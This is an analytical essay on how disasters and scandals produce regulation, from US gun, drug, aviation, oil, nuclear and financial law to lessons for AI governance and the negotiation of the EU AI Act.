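Gun control divides Americans by party about as sharply as any issue, and US states have had enough shootings and bills for researchers to study the whole path from event to law. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2020), by the economists Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin, does this for 1990 to 2014. Poliquin later said they collected more than 20,000 firearm bills and nearly 3,200 enacted laws from the 50 states and sorted them by whether they tightened or loosened restrictions.

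They then compared the change in gun legislation after a mass shooting in the state where it occurred with the change over the same period in other states. This avoids selecting only the shootings that led to a law, because those that led to nothing count just as much. It also largely accounts for change already under way, since a nationwide rise in gun bills would also show up in the states without a shooting. Because nobody can predict which state will have the next mass shooting, the comparison is close to a natural experiment.

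In the year after a mass shooting, legislators in the affected state introduced 15% more firearm bills. Based on the figures above, an average state has about 16 such bills a year, so this amounts to two or three extra bills. The increase was larger when the shooting received more media coverage. Per death, a mass shooting had about 66 times as much effect on the number of bills as an ordinary gun homicide.

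Fewer than one in six of the gun bills in the study became law, so the largest drop-off came between introduction and passage.

Changes in enacted laws depended on which party controlled the legislature. Under Republican control, the number of laws that loosened gun restrictions doubled in the year after a mass shooting. Under Democratic control, the researchers found no significant change in the laws enacted. Across all states, they found no significant increase in laws that tightened restrictions.

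In Kingdon's terms, a shooting opens an agenda window, but people can still describe the problem differently. Supporters of gun control think the killer obtained a weapon too easily, while supporters of gun rights think the victims had no means of defending themselves and see a law that lets more people carry guns as a solution. A party that controls the legislature also sets its agenda, so its view of the problem usually determines which bills come to a vote.

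The finding that stricter laws did not increase is weaker evidence than the finding that looser ones did. If two or three extra bills passed at the usual rate, they would produce less than half a law, which is hard to detect amid the normal variation in how many laws a legislature passes. The method also misses part of the response to the most notorious shootings. If one massacre leads to new laws across the country, comparing states with and without a shooting cancels out the change they share.

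Public support for stricter gun laws was not enough without a sympathetic majority in the legislature. In 2022, Poliquin noted that polls showed most Americans favoured banning assault weapons, yet none of the 30 states with a Republican legislature had such a ban. Senators from those states who broke with their party would have gone against the views of the voters they needed.

Advocates can still prepare for the next event. In an interview with UCLA Anderson Review, Poliquin expected that, because organised campaigning had grown, well-informed supporters of gun control would have specific policies ready each time the issue returned to the news. But disputes can continue after a law passes. By then, more than 400 cities and towns in 20 states had passed resolutions opposing the enforcement of new gun restrictions.

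### Corporate scandals since 1800

The count covering the longest period, from 1800 to 2015, is of corporate scandals and regulations. For *Corporate Scandals and Regulation*, Hail, Tahoun and Wang (2018) searched newspapers in 26 countries for scandals such as fraud, embezzlement and false accounts, and legal records and histories for new rules on accounting and investor protection. They found 2,244 scandals and 1,081 regulations.

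Hail and colleagues tested whether the number of scandals in past years helps to predict new regulation, controlling for past regulation, economic growth, inflation and financial crises. It did for the sample as a whole, and in 14 of the 26 countries when each was tested separately. The ratio of rules to scandals doesn't show that half of all scandals lead to a rule, because both numbers grew as economies and newspapers did, and a rule may have nothing to do with any scandal.

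However, the link appeared only after 1946 and vanished in the early 1970s, so a finding from two centuries of data depends heavily on about 25 years. The researchers point out that scandals and regulations have both been so frequent since 1970 that it is hard to tell which comes first. That explanation is reasonable, but the study still provides little direct evidence about recent decades.

Further scandals also tended to follow regulation, a pattern that was significant in 15 countries. Companies may have moved their misconduct to areas that the new rules didn't cover, or regulators may have failed to enforce the rules. More benignly, the new rules may have made misconduct easier to recognise and prosecute. Incident reporting for AI could have the same effect. A duty to report would reveal failures that companies now keep to themselves, so recorded incidents would rise even if the models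 were no more dangerous.

### Long stability and sudden change

Two American political scientists, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, studied the overall pattern of policy change rather than what follows particular events. In a 1993 book, they set out the theory of punctuated equilibrium, in which policies stay much the same for long periods and then change abruptly. Governments can attend to only a few problems at once, so they neglect most of them until the pressure is too great to ignore, and then they often make large changes to catch up.

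Researchers can test the theory on budgets because they can measure change in the same way for every subject. Baumgartner (2012), in *Discrediting the Status Quo*, plotted almost 4,000 yearly changes in about 60 categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 2008. The great majority fell between a cut of 5% and a rise of 15%. There were few moderate changes but a surprising number of very large ones, including some increases of more than 150%.

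This pattern differs from a bell curve, such as that of adult heights, where moderate differences from the average are common and extreme ones are almost unknown. The researchers argue that spending changes would roughly follow a bell curve if governments responded to every problem in proportion, because thousands of mostly unrelated problems are getting better or worse at any time, and their combined ups and downs should form roughly that shape. The tall peak in the actual figures suggests that governments usually respond too little, and the extremes suggest that they occasionally catch up all at once.

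Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, compare policy change to an earthquake. Friction holds two plates of the earth's crust in place while pressure builds, and when they slip they move a long way. The last push before the slip may be no stronger than earlier ones. Likewise, the crisis just before a new law may be no worse than earlier crises that changed nothing, so a historian who studied only that crisis would overstate its effect.

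The friction in government comes from rules and procedures that make action difficult, including vetoes. If this account is right, change should become more abrupt as an issue moves from the news to bills, laws and budgets, because each stage requires more people to agree. Baumgartner and colleagues tested this in the United States, Belgium and Denmark with a measure called L-kurtosis, which is higher when there are many tiny changes, few moderate ones and some extreme ones. Some of their US results are below.

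| Yearly changes in | L-kurtosis |
|---|---|
| A bell curve, for comparison | 0.12 |
| Bills introduced in the House | 0.21 |
| Laws passed | 0.25 |
| Presidential executive orders | 0.25 |
| *New York Times* stories | 0.28 |
| Hearings in the House | 0.33 |
| Spending authority, by category | 0.48 |
| Total federal spending | 0.54 |

Changes in every government activity measured were more abrupt than a bell curve would predict, and budgets were by far the most abrupt. The earlier stages fit the prediction less well. Newspaper coverage was more abrupt than lawmaking, though it should be among the smoothest series because an editor can change subject overnight. Executive orders were as abrupt as laws, even though an order needs one signature and a law needs majorities in two chambers. The figures for laws count how many Congress passed on each subject, not how much each one changed, so they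 may understate how abrupt lawmaking is.

The budget pattern is well established. *A general empirical law of public budgets* reports it in many Western democracies, both presidential and parliamentary, and at different levels of government. But the pattern shows only that large changes are rare, though more frequent than a bell curve would predict. It doesn't show what set off any particular change, and *Explaining Punctuations* (2013) examines several possible sources. Wars caused many of the largest jumps in total US spending before 1947, but they explain much less about changes in individual programmes since then.

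Spending can also fall abruptly, though sharp increases are more common, partly because a programme's budget can triple but can't fall by more than 100%. The theory applies in both directions. A government can keep an outdated programme for years and then suddenly cut it, just as it can ignore a new problem for years and then suddenly act.

According to Baumgartner, a large change becomes likely when events discredit the existing policy and a credible alternative is available. Defenders of a policy can normally argue that it has worked over time and that replacing it would be risky. A crisis matters most when it makes that argument hard to believe. Even a widely covered deadly event leaves the argument intact if people can blame it on bad luck or on one reckless person.

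Some large changes happen without a crisis. Slow growth looks like stability in yearly figures because each step is small. Adjusted for inflation, US spending on Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, rose from $19 billion in 1967 to almost $500 billion in 2014, mostly through steady annual increases.

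## How did drugs, aviation, oil, finance and nuclear power get their rules?

Individual histories help explain why one disaster leads to a law within months while a bigger one changes very little, which counts of crises and laws can't explain. In most of the cases below, reformers had a proposal before the disaster, and the disaster weakened some of their opponents but rarely all of them.

| Event | Earlier proposal | Main obstacle | Time to a law | Outcome |
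|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, US, 1937 | Food and drug bill of 1933 | Drug makers, publishers, growers, a rival agency | 8 months | Safety evidence required before sale |
| Thalidomide, US, 1962 | Bill to lower drug prices | Drug makers and allied senators | 3 months | Proof that drugs work, but no price measures |
| Grand Canyon collision, 1956 | Unified control of air traffic | Authority split between agencies | 26 months | Federal Aviation Agency |
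| 737 MAX crashes, 2018–19 | Audits critical of the regulator | Support for letting makers certify their own work | 26 months | Closer supervision of makers |
| *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 | Spill liability bills since the 1970s | House and Senate split over state law | 17 months | Oil Pollution Act |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | None close to passing | Senators from both parties | No safety law | Reorganised agency, later regulations |
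| Three Mile Island, 1979 | A pause in new plants | Majority in Congress | 15 months | Emergency plans, regulator's orders |
| Fukushima, as seen in Germany, 2011 | Phase-out law of 2002 | Governing coalition | 4 months | Closure of every reactor |
| Enron and WorldCom, 2001–02 | Limits on auditors | Accounting firms | 8 months | Sarbanes-Oxley Act |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | Consumer finance agency | Banks, Senate filibuster | 22 months | Dodd-Frank Act |

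Famous cases like these do not show how often crises lead to new rules. *Policy Shock* (2017), a book by Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes, does not show this either, because its editors wanted to know how change comes about and so mostly studied crises that led to it. In the closing chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, they suggest Hurricane Katrina as a crisis without significant regulatory change. They also mention a change without a crisis, the US acid rain programme that Congress created in 1990.

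### Drug law in 1938 and 1962

Under the US drug law of 1906, a company could sell a new medicine without testing whether it was safe. In 1933 Rexford Tugwell, an official in the Department of Agriculture, gathered a group to draft a replacement. David Cavers, a law professor in the group, later wrote in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that Congress took five years and one day to agree on a final text.

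The bill's many opponents objected to different parts of it. Makers of patent medicines wanted to limit the power of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to seize a product in many places at once. Publishers feared that official quality grades for food would reduce advertising for branded goods. Fruit growers disliked the limits on pesticide residues, and the Federal Trade Commission wanted to keep its control over advertising.

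Cavers believed that the industries could have defeated the bill but that they feared losing their customers' goodwill if they did so openly. They tried to narrow it instead. They faced little public pressure, since the *New York Times* seems to have put the bill on its front page only once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

In September 1937, a Tennessee company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and nobody had tested the mixture for toxicity. The mixture killed 105 people, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug*. The American Medical Association's laboratory quickly identified the poison.

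The FDA could seize Elixir Sulfanilamide only because its name was misleading. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine 1981) explains that "elixir" implied the product contained alcohol, which it didn't. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal grounds to recover it. The flaw in this law was easy to understand, and President Roosevelt signed its replacement in June 1938.

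The new law also went further than the reformers had thought possible. In 1933 the drafters had kept to the FDA's existing role of catching offenders after the event. Cavers thought a licensing system was politically impractical and doubted that the science was ready for one. After the deaths, Congress added a section requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. This requirement was weaker than a full licence, because a company could sell the drug if the FDA didn't act within 60 days.

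But the deaths didn't help the reformers on advertising, where the Trade Commission kept its authority under a separate 1938 law. This was probably because the elixir exposed the lack of safety testing and had little to do with advertisements.

The next major reform began as an attempt to make medicines cheaper. Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the drug industry in 1959 and proposed changes to drug patents, but by the summer of 1962 his bill was losing momentum. In July, Americans learned about thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had refused to approve it, but its American distributor had given doctors more than 2.5 million tablets for trials on some 20,000 patients.

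President Kennedy signed the new law in October. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they could no longer sell one just because the FDA had missed a deadline. The law no longer included most of Kefauver's measures on prices.

The 1962 law addressed the disaster that prompted it less directly than the 1938 law had. Kelsey had used powers from 1938 to keep thalidomide off the market, and few people had complained that the drug didn't work as a sedative. The Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes two drug researchers who argue that the 1962 rules alone would not have kept it out of the United States. A policy entrepreneur can therefore use a window to pass a proposal that addresses a somewhat different problem from the one that opened it.

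### Air crashes in the 1950s and 2010s

The Grand Canyon collision looks like a simple case of a crash leading to a law. On 30 June 1956, two airliners collided above the canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Two years later, Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

But the reform had started earlier. *Federal Aviation Act (1958)*, an encyclopedia entry, dates the campaign for it to the early 1950s. According to *Air Law*, a contemporary article in the *Michigan Law Review*, President Eisenhower appointed Edward Curtis as his adviser on aviation facilities in February 1956, four months before the collision. In May 1957 Curtis recommended creating an independent agency by 1959. Congress created a temporary board that year to modernise air traffic control, but did not yet decide whether to create the independent agency.

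In the spring of 1958, two collisions between military and civilian aircraft killed 61 people. Eisenhower asked Congress for the new agency in June and signed the law in August. Although fewer people had died than in 1956, these crashes were better evidence for unified control of military and civilian flights, and Curtis's plan was now available. The FAA's history also mentions the coming introduction of jet airliners, so Congress might have acted soon even without the collisions.

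Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, a model the FAA had certified as safe, crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Brookings' *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority* describes how a badly designed safety system contributed to both accidents. The FAA had let Boeing employees do part of the certification on its behalf. Weeks before the first crash, Congress had passed a law that gave manufacturers an even larger role.

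Regulators around the world could ground the aircraft without new legislation, so the immediate danger ended long before Congress acted. In December 2020, Congress attached a certification law to a must-pass spending bill. The law required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and required the FAA to approve the manufacturers' employees who acted on its behalf.

Congress kept the system of delegation, however, and soon relaxed part of the new law. The 2020 act had set a deadline after which new aircraft types needed a modern system for alerting the crew. Two later versions of the MAX were going to miss that deadline. In December 2022, Congress used another spending bill to exempt them, on condition that Boeing made other safety improvements.

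### *Exxon Valdez* and Deepwater Horizon

The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress had been discussing spill liability since the 1970s, but its two chambers couldn't agree on whether federal law should preempt, or override, state laws that made polluters pay more. The House had tended to favour a uniform system that fitted international agreements, while leading senators wanted states to remain free to go further.

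Further spills kept the subject in the news in 1989 and 1990. The House dropped its opposition to stricter state liability laws, and no member of either chamber voted against the final text. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 raised the federal limits on liability, required plans for responding to spills and gave the industry until 2015 to phase out tankers without double hulls. States could still impose stricter liability.

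In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed eleven workers, and the well released more than ten times as much oil as the *Exxon Valdez*. The House narrowly passed a bill on offshore drilling in July, but the Senate never voted on it.

One dispute was over the 1990 act's $75 million limit on the damages an offshore operator had to pay on top of cleanup costs. Some senators tried to raise it to $10 billion. Opponents, including Democrats from oil-producing states, argued that smaller companies could then no longer get insurance. BP agreed to pay more than the limit, which made a new law less urgent. By the time the House voted, engineers had capped the well, and in November the Republicans won control of the House.

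Economic interests on the Gulf coast also differed from those in Alaska's fishing towns. Many Louisiana residents suffered from the spill but depended on drilling for work, and their politicians campaigned to end a temporary ban on deepwater wells. In 2012 Congress sent most of the fines from the spill to the Gulf states. The money paid for restoration but did not make drilling safer.

The executive branch had more freedom to act. The Interior Department broke up its drilling regulator, which had also collected revenue from the industry, and issued stricter well-control rules in 2016. A new administration relaxed them in 2019. Rules that avoid the veto players in Congress are easier to adopt, but the next president can undo them in the same way.

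### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Fukushima

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped and nobody died in the accident, but it received enormous publicity. The House rejected a temporary halt to construction permits. In 1980 Congress required emergency plans for new plants. Most of the other changes came from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could order better control rooms and training under its existing powers.

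The companies also set up their own institute to inspect one another's plants. They had a strong reason to cooperate, since an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Utilities in the United States had begun cancelling reactor orders several years before the accident, so it was not the only cause of the decline in nuclear construction there.

The Fukushima disaster in Japan in March 2011 allows a better comparison, because governments were responding to the same accident. Germany had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, but in late 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the life of the country's reactors by an average of 12 years. Days after the accident, she suspended that decision and ordered the oldest reactors to shut down. Parliament voted in June to close the rest by 2022, and the last three shut in April 2023 after a short delay.

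The accident revealed nothing new about German reactors, but Merkel, the most reluctant player in the terms of the veto player model, changed her position. Her coalition had blocked a phase-out that the opposition already supported, so few obstacles then remained. An election in Baden-Württemberg two weeks after the accident made delay politically riskier, and her party lost the state after governing it for almost six decades.

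France, which got about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power, kept its reactors and required more emergency equipment. The US regulator also ordered more equipment, and it licensed two new reactors in Georgia less than a year after the accident.

Japan replaced its nuclear regulator, which had been part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The new regulator set stricter standards, and no reactor operated for almost two years from 2013. But in 2023 Japan passed a law that allows some reactors to run for more than 60 years.

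*Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014), a presentation of the research behind *Policy Shock*, lists several influences that could explain such different responses. A crisis is more likely to bring significant change if the government has already invested in a blocked reform, if the harm is severe and has clear villains and victims, and if people think the same thing could happen to them. Change is also more likely if reformers can tell a persuasive story about the crisis, or if similar events follow.

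Germany had a blocked reform, and the *Exxon Valdez* case had both a blocked reform and later spills. Deepwater Horizon had severe harm, a clear villain and months of television coverage, but Balleisen still asked whether the resulting change was limited or cosmetic. The list describes the demand for reform well but leaves out who could block it.

### Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank

In 1999, the chairman of the US securities regulator began pressing to stop accounting firms from selling consulting services to the companies they audited, but the firms and their supporters in Congress forced him to compromise. Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts, went bankrupt in December 2001. A bill with stricter limits on this consulting was moving slowly through the Senate in June 2002 when WorldCom, a telephone company, admitted to misreporting $3.8 billion in expenses. President George W.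 Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act within five weeks.

The financial crisis of 2008 led to a slower and much larger law, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. It created a consumer protection agency that the law professor Elizabeth Warren had proposed in 2007. It also tightened supervision of large banks and, through the Volcker rule, restricted their trading on their own account. The Senate passed the final version with exactly 60 votes, including that of Scott Brown, a Republican who had insisted on dropping a $19 billion levy on large financial companies. In Krehbiel's model, Brown was close to the filibuster pivot, so he could change the bill.

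### Do crises produce bad laws?

Yale law professor Roberta Romano thinks both acts were largely mistakes, and that the way Congress passed them explains why. In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, she argues that legislators who want to be re-elected must be seen to act quickly in a financial crisis. They don't yet know what caused the crisis, so they adopt proposals that policy entrepreneurs had prepared for other problems. They leave difficult details to regulators, whom they can blame later.

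Romano sees a warning sign in the ready proposal that Kingdon regarded as a condition for success. Her main example is the requirement in Sarbanes-Oxley that a company's audit committee consist of independent directors. In *Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), she reviewed the existing research and found no study that linked this independence to better company performance. That finding doesn't settle whether independent committees protect investors from fraud, but she also found little support for the idea that the reforms would prevent audit failures.

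Dodd-Frank required about 400 sets of regulations, and agencies missed 104 deadlines in its first year. Romano also notes that the law is 848 pages long, compared with 66 for Sarbanes-Oxley and 37 for the main banking law of 1933. Length is a poor measure of whether a law works, but the missed deadlines support her view that Congress asked for more than agencies could do.

Romano also complains that mistakes last. Congress took eight years to exempt the smallest companies from an expensive audit of their internal controls under Sarbanes-Oxley. A new crisis can also keep Congress from fixing an old law. Her *Does the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Have a Future?* notes that the events of 2008 drew Congress away from efforts to revise the audit requirement. Her postscript, *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, describes the result as a one-way ratchet, in which each crisis adds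 rules to those already in place.

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, accepts that financial reform usually follows a crash, but he rejects Romano's advice to wait for calm and better information. Coffee (2012) argues in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* that banks usually win because investors are numerous and badly organised, while banks are few, well funded and always have a stake in the rules. A crisis makes it worthwhile for a political entrepreneur to organise everyone else. If reformers waited, they would usually get no law at all.

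Coffee also thinks the rules weaken once public anger fades. Agencies write them cautiously and enforce them half-heartedly, and Congress later repeals parts of them. He calls this cycle the regulatory sine curve. In *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, Coffee (2018) traces it back to the South Sea Bubble of 1720 but says it has become much faster. The main American laws of the 1930s lasted about half a century with little change, while the retreat from Dodd-Frank began within a few years. For example, regulators never adopted its planned limits on bankers' bonuses.

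Romano and Coffee disagree about how long it took to weaken the audit requirement. Romano points out that Congress took eight years to exempt the smallest companies, while Coffee says opponents cut the requirement back quickly, since regulators had relaxed the audit standard as early as 2006. Both can be right, because regulators can weaken a law long before Congress agrees to amend it.

The evidence doesn't fit either theory completely. Congress loosened Dodd-Frank in 2018 with votes from both parties, which is hard to reconcile with a ratchet. It raised the threshold at which banks automatically faced the strictest supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Coffee himself thought $50 billion was probably too low and $250 billion perhaps too high.

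In *Regulatory Burden and Bank Risk*, Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz (2022) studied 91 US banking groups and found that the large ones that benefited from the change took more risk afterwards, became more profitable and spent less on compliance. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 with about $200 billion in assets, the Federal Reserve's own review attributed the failure partly to the looser rules.

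Banks do not always win after a crisis. *After Dodd-Frank* (Ziegler and Woolley, 2015) examines how agencies wrote the rules on derivatives and on risks to the whole financial system. Small advocacy groups joined with others to keep the industry from dominating the process as it had after earlier reforms.

Romano proposes a sunset clause, under which a law expires unless Congress renews it. This would force legislators to correct mistakes, but it would also make expiry the default. Opponents could then end a law by getting one veto player to refuse renewal, instead of needing every veto player to agree to repeal it. If Coffee is right about who pays attention in quiet years, many useful rules would expire along with the bad ones. Requiring a review without automatic expiry would avoid this problem but put less pressure on Congress.

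Outside finance, the drug laws offer some support to both sides. The 1962 law reused a proposal that had little to do with thalidomide, much as Romano would expect. But the safety section that Congress added in 1938, also during a crisis, addressed the cause of the deaths and later helped keep thalidomide off the American market. Knowing what caused a crisis may matter more than waiting for it to pass before legislating.

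### How far the comparison with AI goes

The drug and aviation laws followed undisputed deaths. Some AI accidents could be just as visible, but harm from an AI model may also be spread across many people or involve a person who misused the model. In this respect AI may be closer to finance. Coffee argues that voters never had a clear idea of who was to blame for the 2008 crisis, which made the rules that followed easier to weaken. Three Mile Island is a partial exception because it changed the rules without visible injuries, but people had already feared nuclear accidents for years.

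Investigators could also establish what had gone wrong. A laboratory could find the poison in a bottle, and air crash investigators could examine wreckage and flight recorders. AI developers often can't explain why a model behaved as it did, and outsiders may depend on them for the records. If the cause stays uncertain, opponents of a new rule can say the rule wouldn't have prevented the accident.

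*Policy Shock* recommends permanent expert bodies to investigate crises, and the US National Transportation Safety Board is the usual model. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center found that cybersecurity had no equivalent body to conduct authoritative, independent investigations and publish the lessons. Incident reporting for AI would supply some of the facts, but someone would still need the power to investigate beyond what was reported.

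Most of these industries already had a regulator. FDA officials helped draft the 1933 bill and could explain from experience where the old law failed, and the nuclear regulator could order changes without waiting for Congress. No US federal agency has comparable authority over frontier developers, so reformers may have to win agreement on a new institution as well as a new rule. But an existing regulator isn't always an advantage. The Federal Trade Commission fought to keep its own powers in the 1930s, and the FAA had relied too heavily on Boeing.

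AI may differ from these industries most in how fast it changes. Balleisen observes that regulatory change after a crisis often takes a decade or more. That was tolerable for oil tankers, which stay in service for decades, but a new AI model may be out of date before a legislature finishes its hearings. Romano's argument that financial rules tend to address outdated problems could apply even more strongly to AI.

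A dangerous AI model can also be harder to withdraw than a dangerous drug. In 1937 FDA inspectors tracked down salesmen and sales slips across the country, and with other officials they recovered more than 97% of the elixir. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, nobody can be sure of recovering every copy.

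## How did the European Union adopt its AI Act and then reopen it?

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 after three years of work and amended it in 2026, before the largest part of it had taken effect. The Act mostly regulates AI according to how it is used. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and places strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A separate set of rules covers general-purpose models, including those behind ChatGPT. These rules matter most to frontier developers, and they were not in the first draft.

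### Who has to agree

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. A proposal passes only if two veto players accept it: the European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council of the EU, where ministers represent the 27 national governments. Both can rewrite the proposal, so the Commission has less power than an agenda setter whose text they could only accept or reject. The final wording usually comes from a trilogue, in which negotiators for the Parliament and the Council bargain with the Commission. The other members then vote on a deal they can't easily change.

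Parliament decides by a majority of the votes cast. The Council needs a qualified majority, which means at least 55% of the governments (15 of 27) representing at least 65% of the EU's population. According to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority* page, the population condition does not apply if fewer than four governments vote against, and an abstention counts as a vote against. Any 13 governments can therefore block a law, as can four that represent more than 35% of the population.

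The table below applies the rule to the population shares in Agence Europe's *Updated population figures of EU Member States for calculation of qualified majority* (2022): 18.59% for Germany, 15.16% for France, 13.32% for Italy and 0.12% for Malta.

| Governments against or abstaining | Governments in favour | Population in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France | 25 | 66.25% | Passes |
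| Germany, France, Italy | 24 | 52.93% | Passes, because fewer than four oppose it |
| Germany, France, Italy, Malta | 23 | 52.81% | Fails |

Germany, France and Italy together have far more than 35% of the EU's population, but they need a fourth government to block a law, and even Malta's abstention would be enough. The Council is formally a single veto player, but what it will accept depends on a few pivotal governments, much as what the US Senate will accept depends on pivotal senators in Krehbiel's model.

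### How general-purpose models entered the Act

When the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it based each duty on what an AI system was for. A tool for screening job applicants would face strict rules, while a spam filter would not. A general-purpose model could do both jobs and many others, so it didn't fit any category. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) recalls that his employer (the Future of Life Institute) and other groups pointed out this gap in an August 2021 public consultation.

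The Council's presidency passes to another government every six months, and its holder drafts compromises. In November 2021, Slovenia held the presidency and suggested that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment. France, which held the presidency next, proposed separate rules for general-purpose models. By December 2022, the governments had agreed that providers of general-purpose systems should have some obligations.

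In June 2023, Parliament went further and proposed dedicated rules, with tiers of duties, for what people then called foundation models. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, describe this as the first draft to take full account of the new models. Parliament wanted to regulate the whole chain, from the model's developer to the companies that build products with it. If developers had to look for risks, test their models and document them, they could catch a problem such as a language bias before it reached any product.

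### France, Germany and Italy resist

The heads of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft travelled to Europe to lobby against Parliament's plan. But Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, thinks two European start-ups, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had the decisive influence. Both told their governments that the Act would harm Europe's AI industry while American and Chinese companies pulled ahead.

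Mistral was a few months old and had 22 employees. Its main lobbyist, Cédric O, had been the French government's secretary of state for digital affairs. In that post he had called for more regulation, even if that made Europe's rules differ from America's. In 2023 he helped organise an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness.

Aleph Alpha met German ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023. It argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the models themselves, and the German government took up the same argument. In October, French, German and Italian officials met industry representatives, and Germany's economy minister then called for "innovation-friendly" rules on general-purpose AI.

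The access and timing make it plausible that the lobbying worked, but they don't prove it. France had promoted separate rules for models in 2022, before Mistral existed, so lobbying may have moved its ideal point in the veto player model. But Parliament's plan went further than the governments had gone in 2022, so France could have opposed it without changing its mind.

The Council doesn't vote during a trilogue, so the three governments never had to show that a fourth supported them. Gstrein and colleagues list Spain with the three among the states that challenged Parliament's emphasis on fundamental rights, but that dispute was broader.

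The election calendar strengthened their position. Voters were due to elect a new Parliament in June 2024, and the text still needed legal editing and a vote in each institution. If the talks had failed that winter, a Parliament with different members and priorities might have inherited the unfinished Act. That prospect probably worried the members who had worked on it for more than two years more than it worried the governments content to leave models unregulated.

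Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023 after about 36 hours of talks. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Parliament gave up most of the binding duties it had wanted for all general-purpose models, such as checks on fundamental rights. Providers still have to document their models, give information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers that release a model under an open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk".

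Parliament kept stricter duties for models with systemic risk. According to Uuk, providers of these models must evaluate and attack-test them, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the Commission can change.

The three governments didn't get what they wanted either, since the Act regulates models as well as uses. The threshold looked like their main success. In early 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory complained that GPT-4 was the only model above it. But a fixed threshold covers more models as developers use more computation, so the concession industry won in 2023 weakens unless the Commission raises the threshold.

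Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council followed in May.

### Did ChatGPT open the window?

In many accounts of the Act, ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, forced Europe to regulate general-purpose models. Gstrein and colleagues write that its popularity surprised EU legislators in 2023. One of their sources is Kai Zenner, who advised a member of the European Parliament. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and its success started a debate about whether general-purpose models needed their own laws.

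ChatGPT can't explain the first obligations on general-purpose AI. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* places the governments' agreement on 6 December 2022, only six days after ChatGPT's release, so they must have negotiated nearly all of that text earlier. Uuk helped to shape the rules on general-purpose AI, and his account flatters his own organisation, but his main point doesn't depend on his word.

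There is also some evidence that ChatGPT's release had little effect on how Parliament talked about AI. CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary from a German research institute, reports a study by Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer of the narratives in parliamentary documents from 2020 to 2024. Throughout this period, the documents presented AI as something governments could manage through coordinated regulation, and they mostly portrayed the people and organisations involved positively.

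But a parliament can keep the same general view of a technology and still write new duties for a new version of it, as Parliament did in June 2023. *Post-GPT Policy* (Kajava, Öhman and colleagues, 2025) looks for more specific concerns in EU policy documents and media articles from the period around ChatGPT and the Act, and finds an emphasis on cybersecurity, unequal access to computing power and risks that occur at scale. The concern about scale suits general-purpose models well, because a fault in one model can affect every product built on it. But since the study covers the press as well as official texts, we can't infer from it what motivated the legislators.

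General-purpose models most likely entered the AI Act negotiations because the window was already open. The Commission's proposal had put AI before both veto players in April 2021, and negotiators took up these models in the talks that followed, much as Howlett describes for spillover windows. ChatGPT drew more attention to the models while Parliament was still writing its position. Uuk says that it made the gap politically impossible to ignore and that the resulting urgency shaped Parliament's plan.

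The difference between the governments' text of December 2022 and Parliament's text of June 2023 is a rough upper limit on ChatGPT's effect on the draft law in that period. The true effect was probably smaller, because Parliament might have asked for more than the governments even without ChatGPT.

ChatGPT's release increased the demand for rules on models, but it also increased the number of influential people who wanted to weaken them. The excitement that followed helped Aleph Alpha and other European start-ups raise money, and politicians worried about falling behind the United States.

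### The Digital Omnibus

Within months of the Act's adoption, European politics turned towards deregulation. A 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, described Europe's economy as falling behind, and in November 2024 EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution". Fudan University's *The EU AI Act's First Revision* (2026) counts ten packages of simplifying amendments that the Commission proposed from February 2025. The Commission published the seventh, the Digital Omnibus, on 19 November 2025, and it included a proposal to amend the AI Act.

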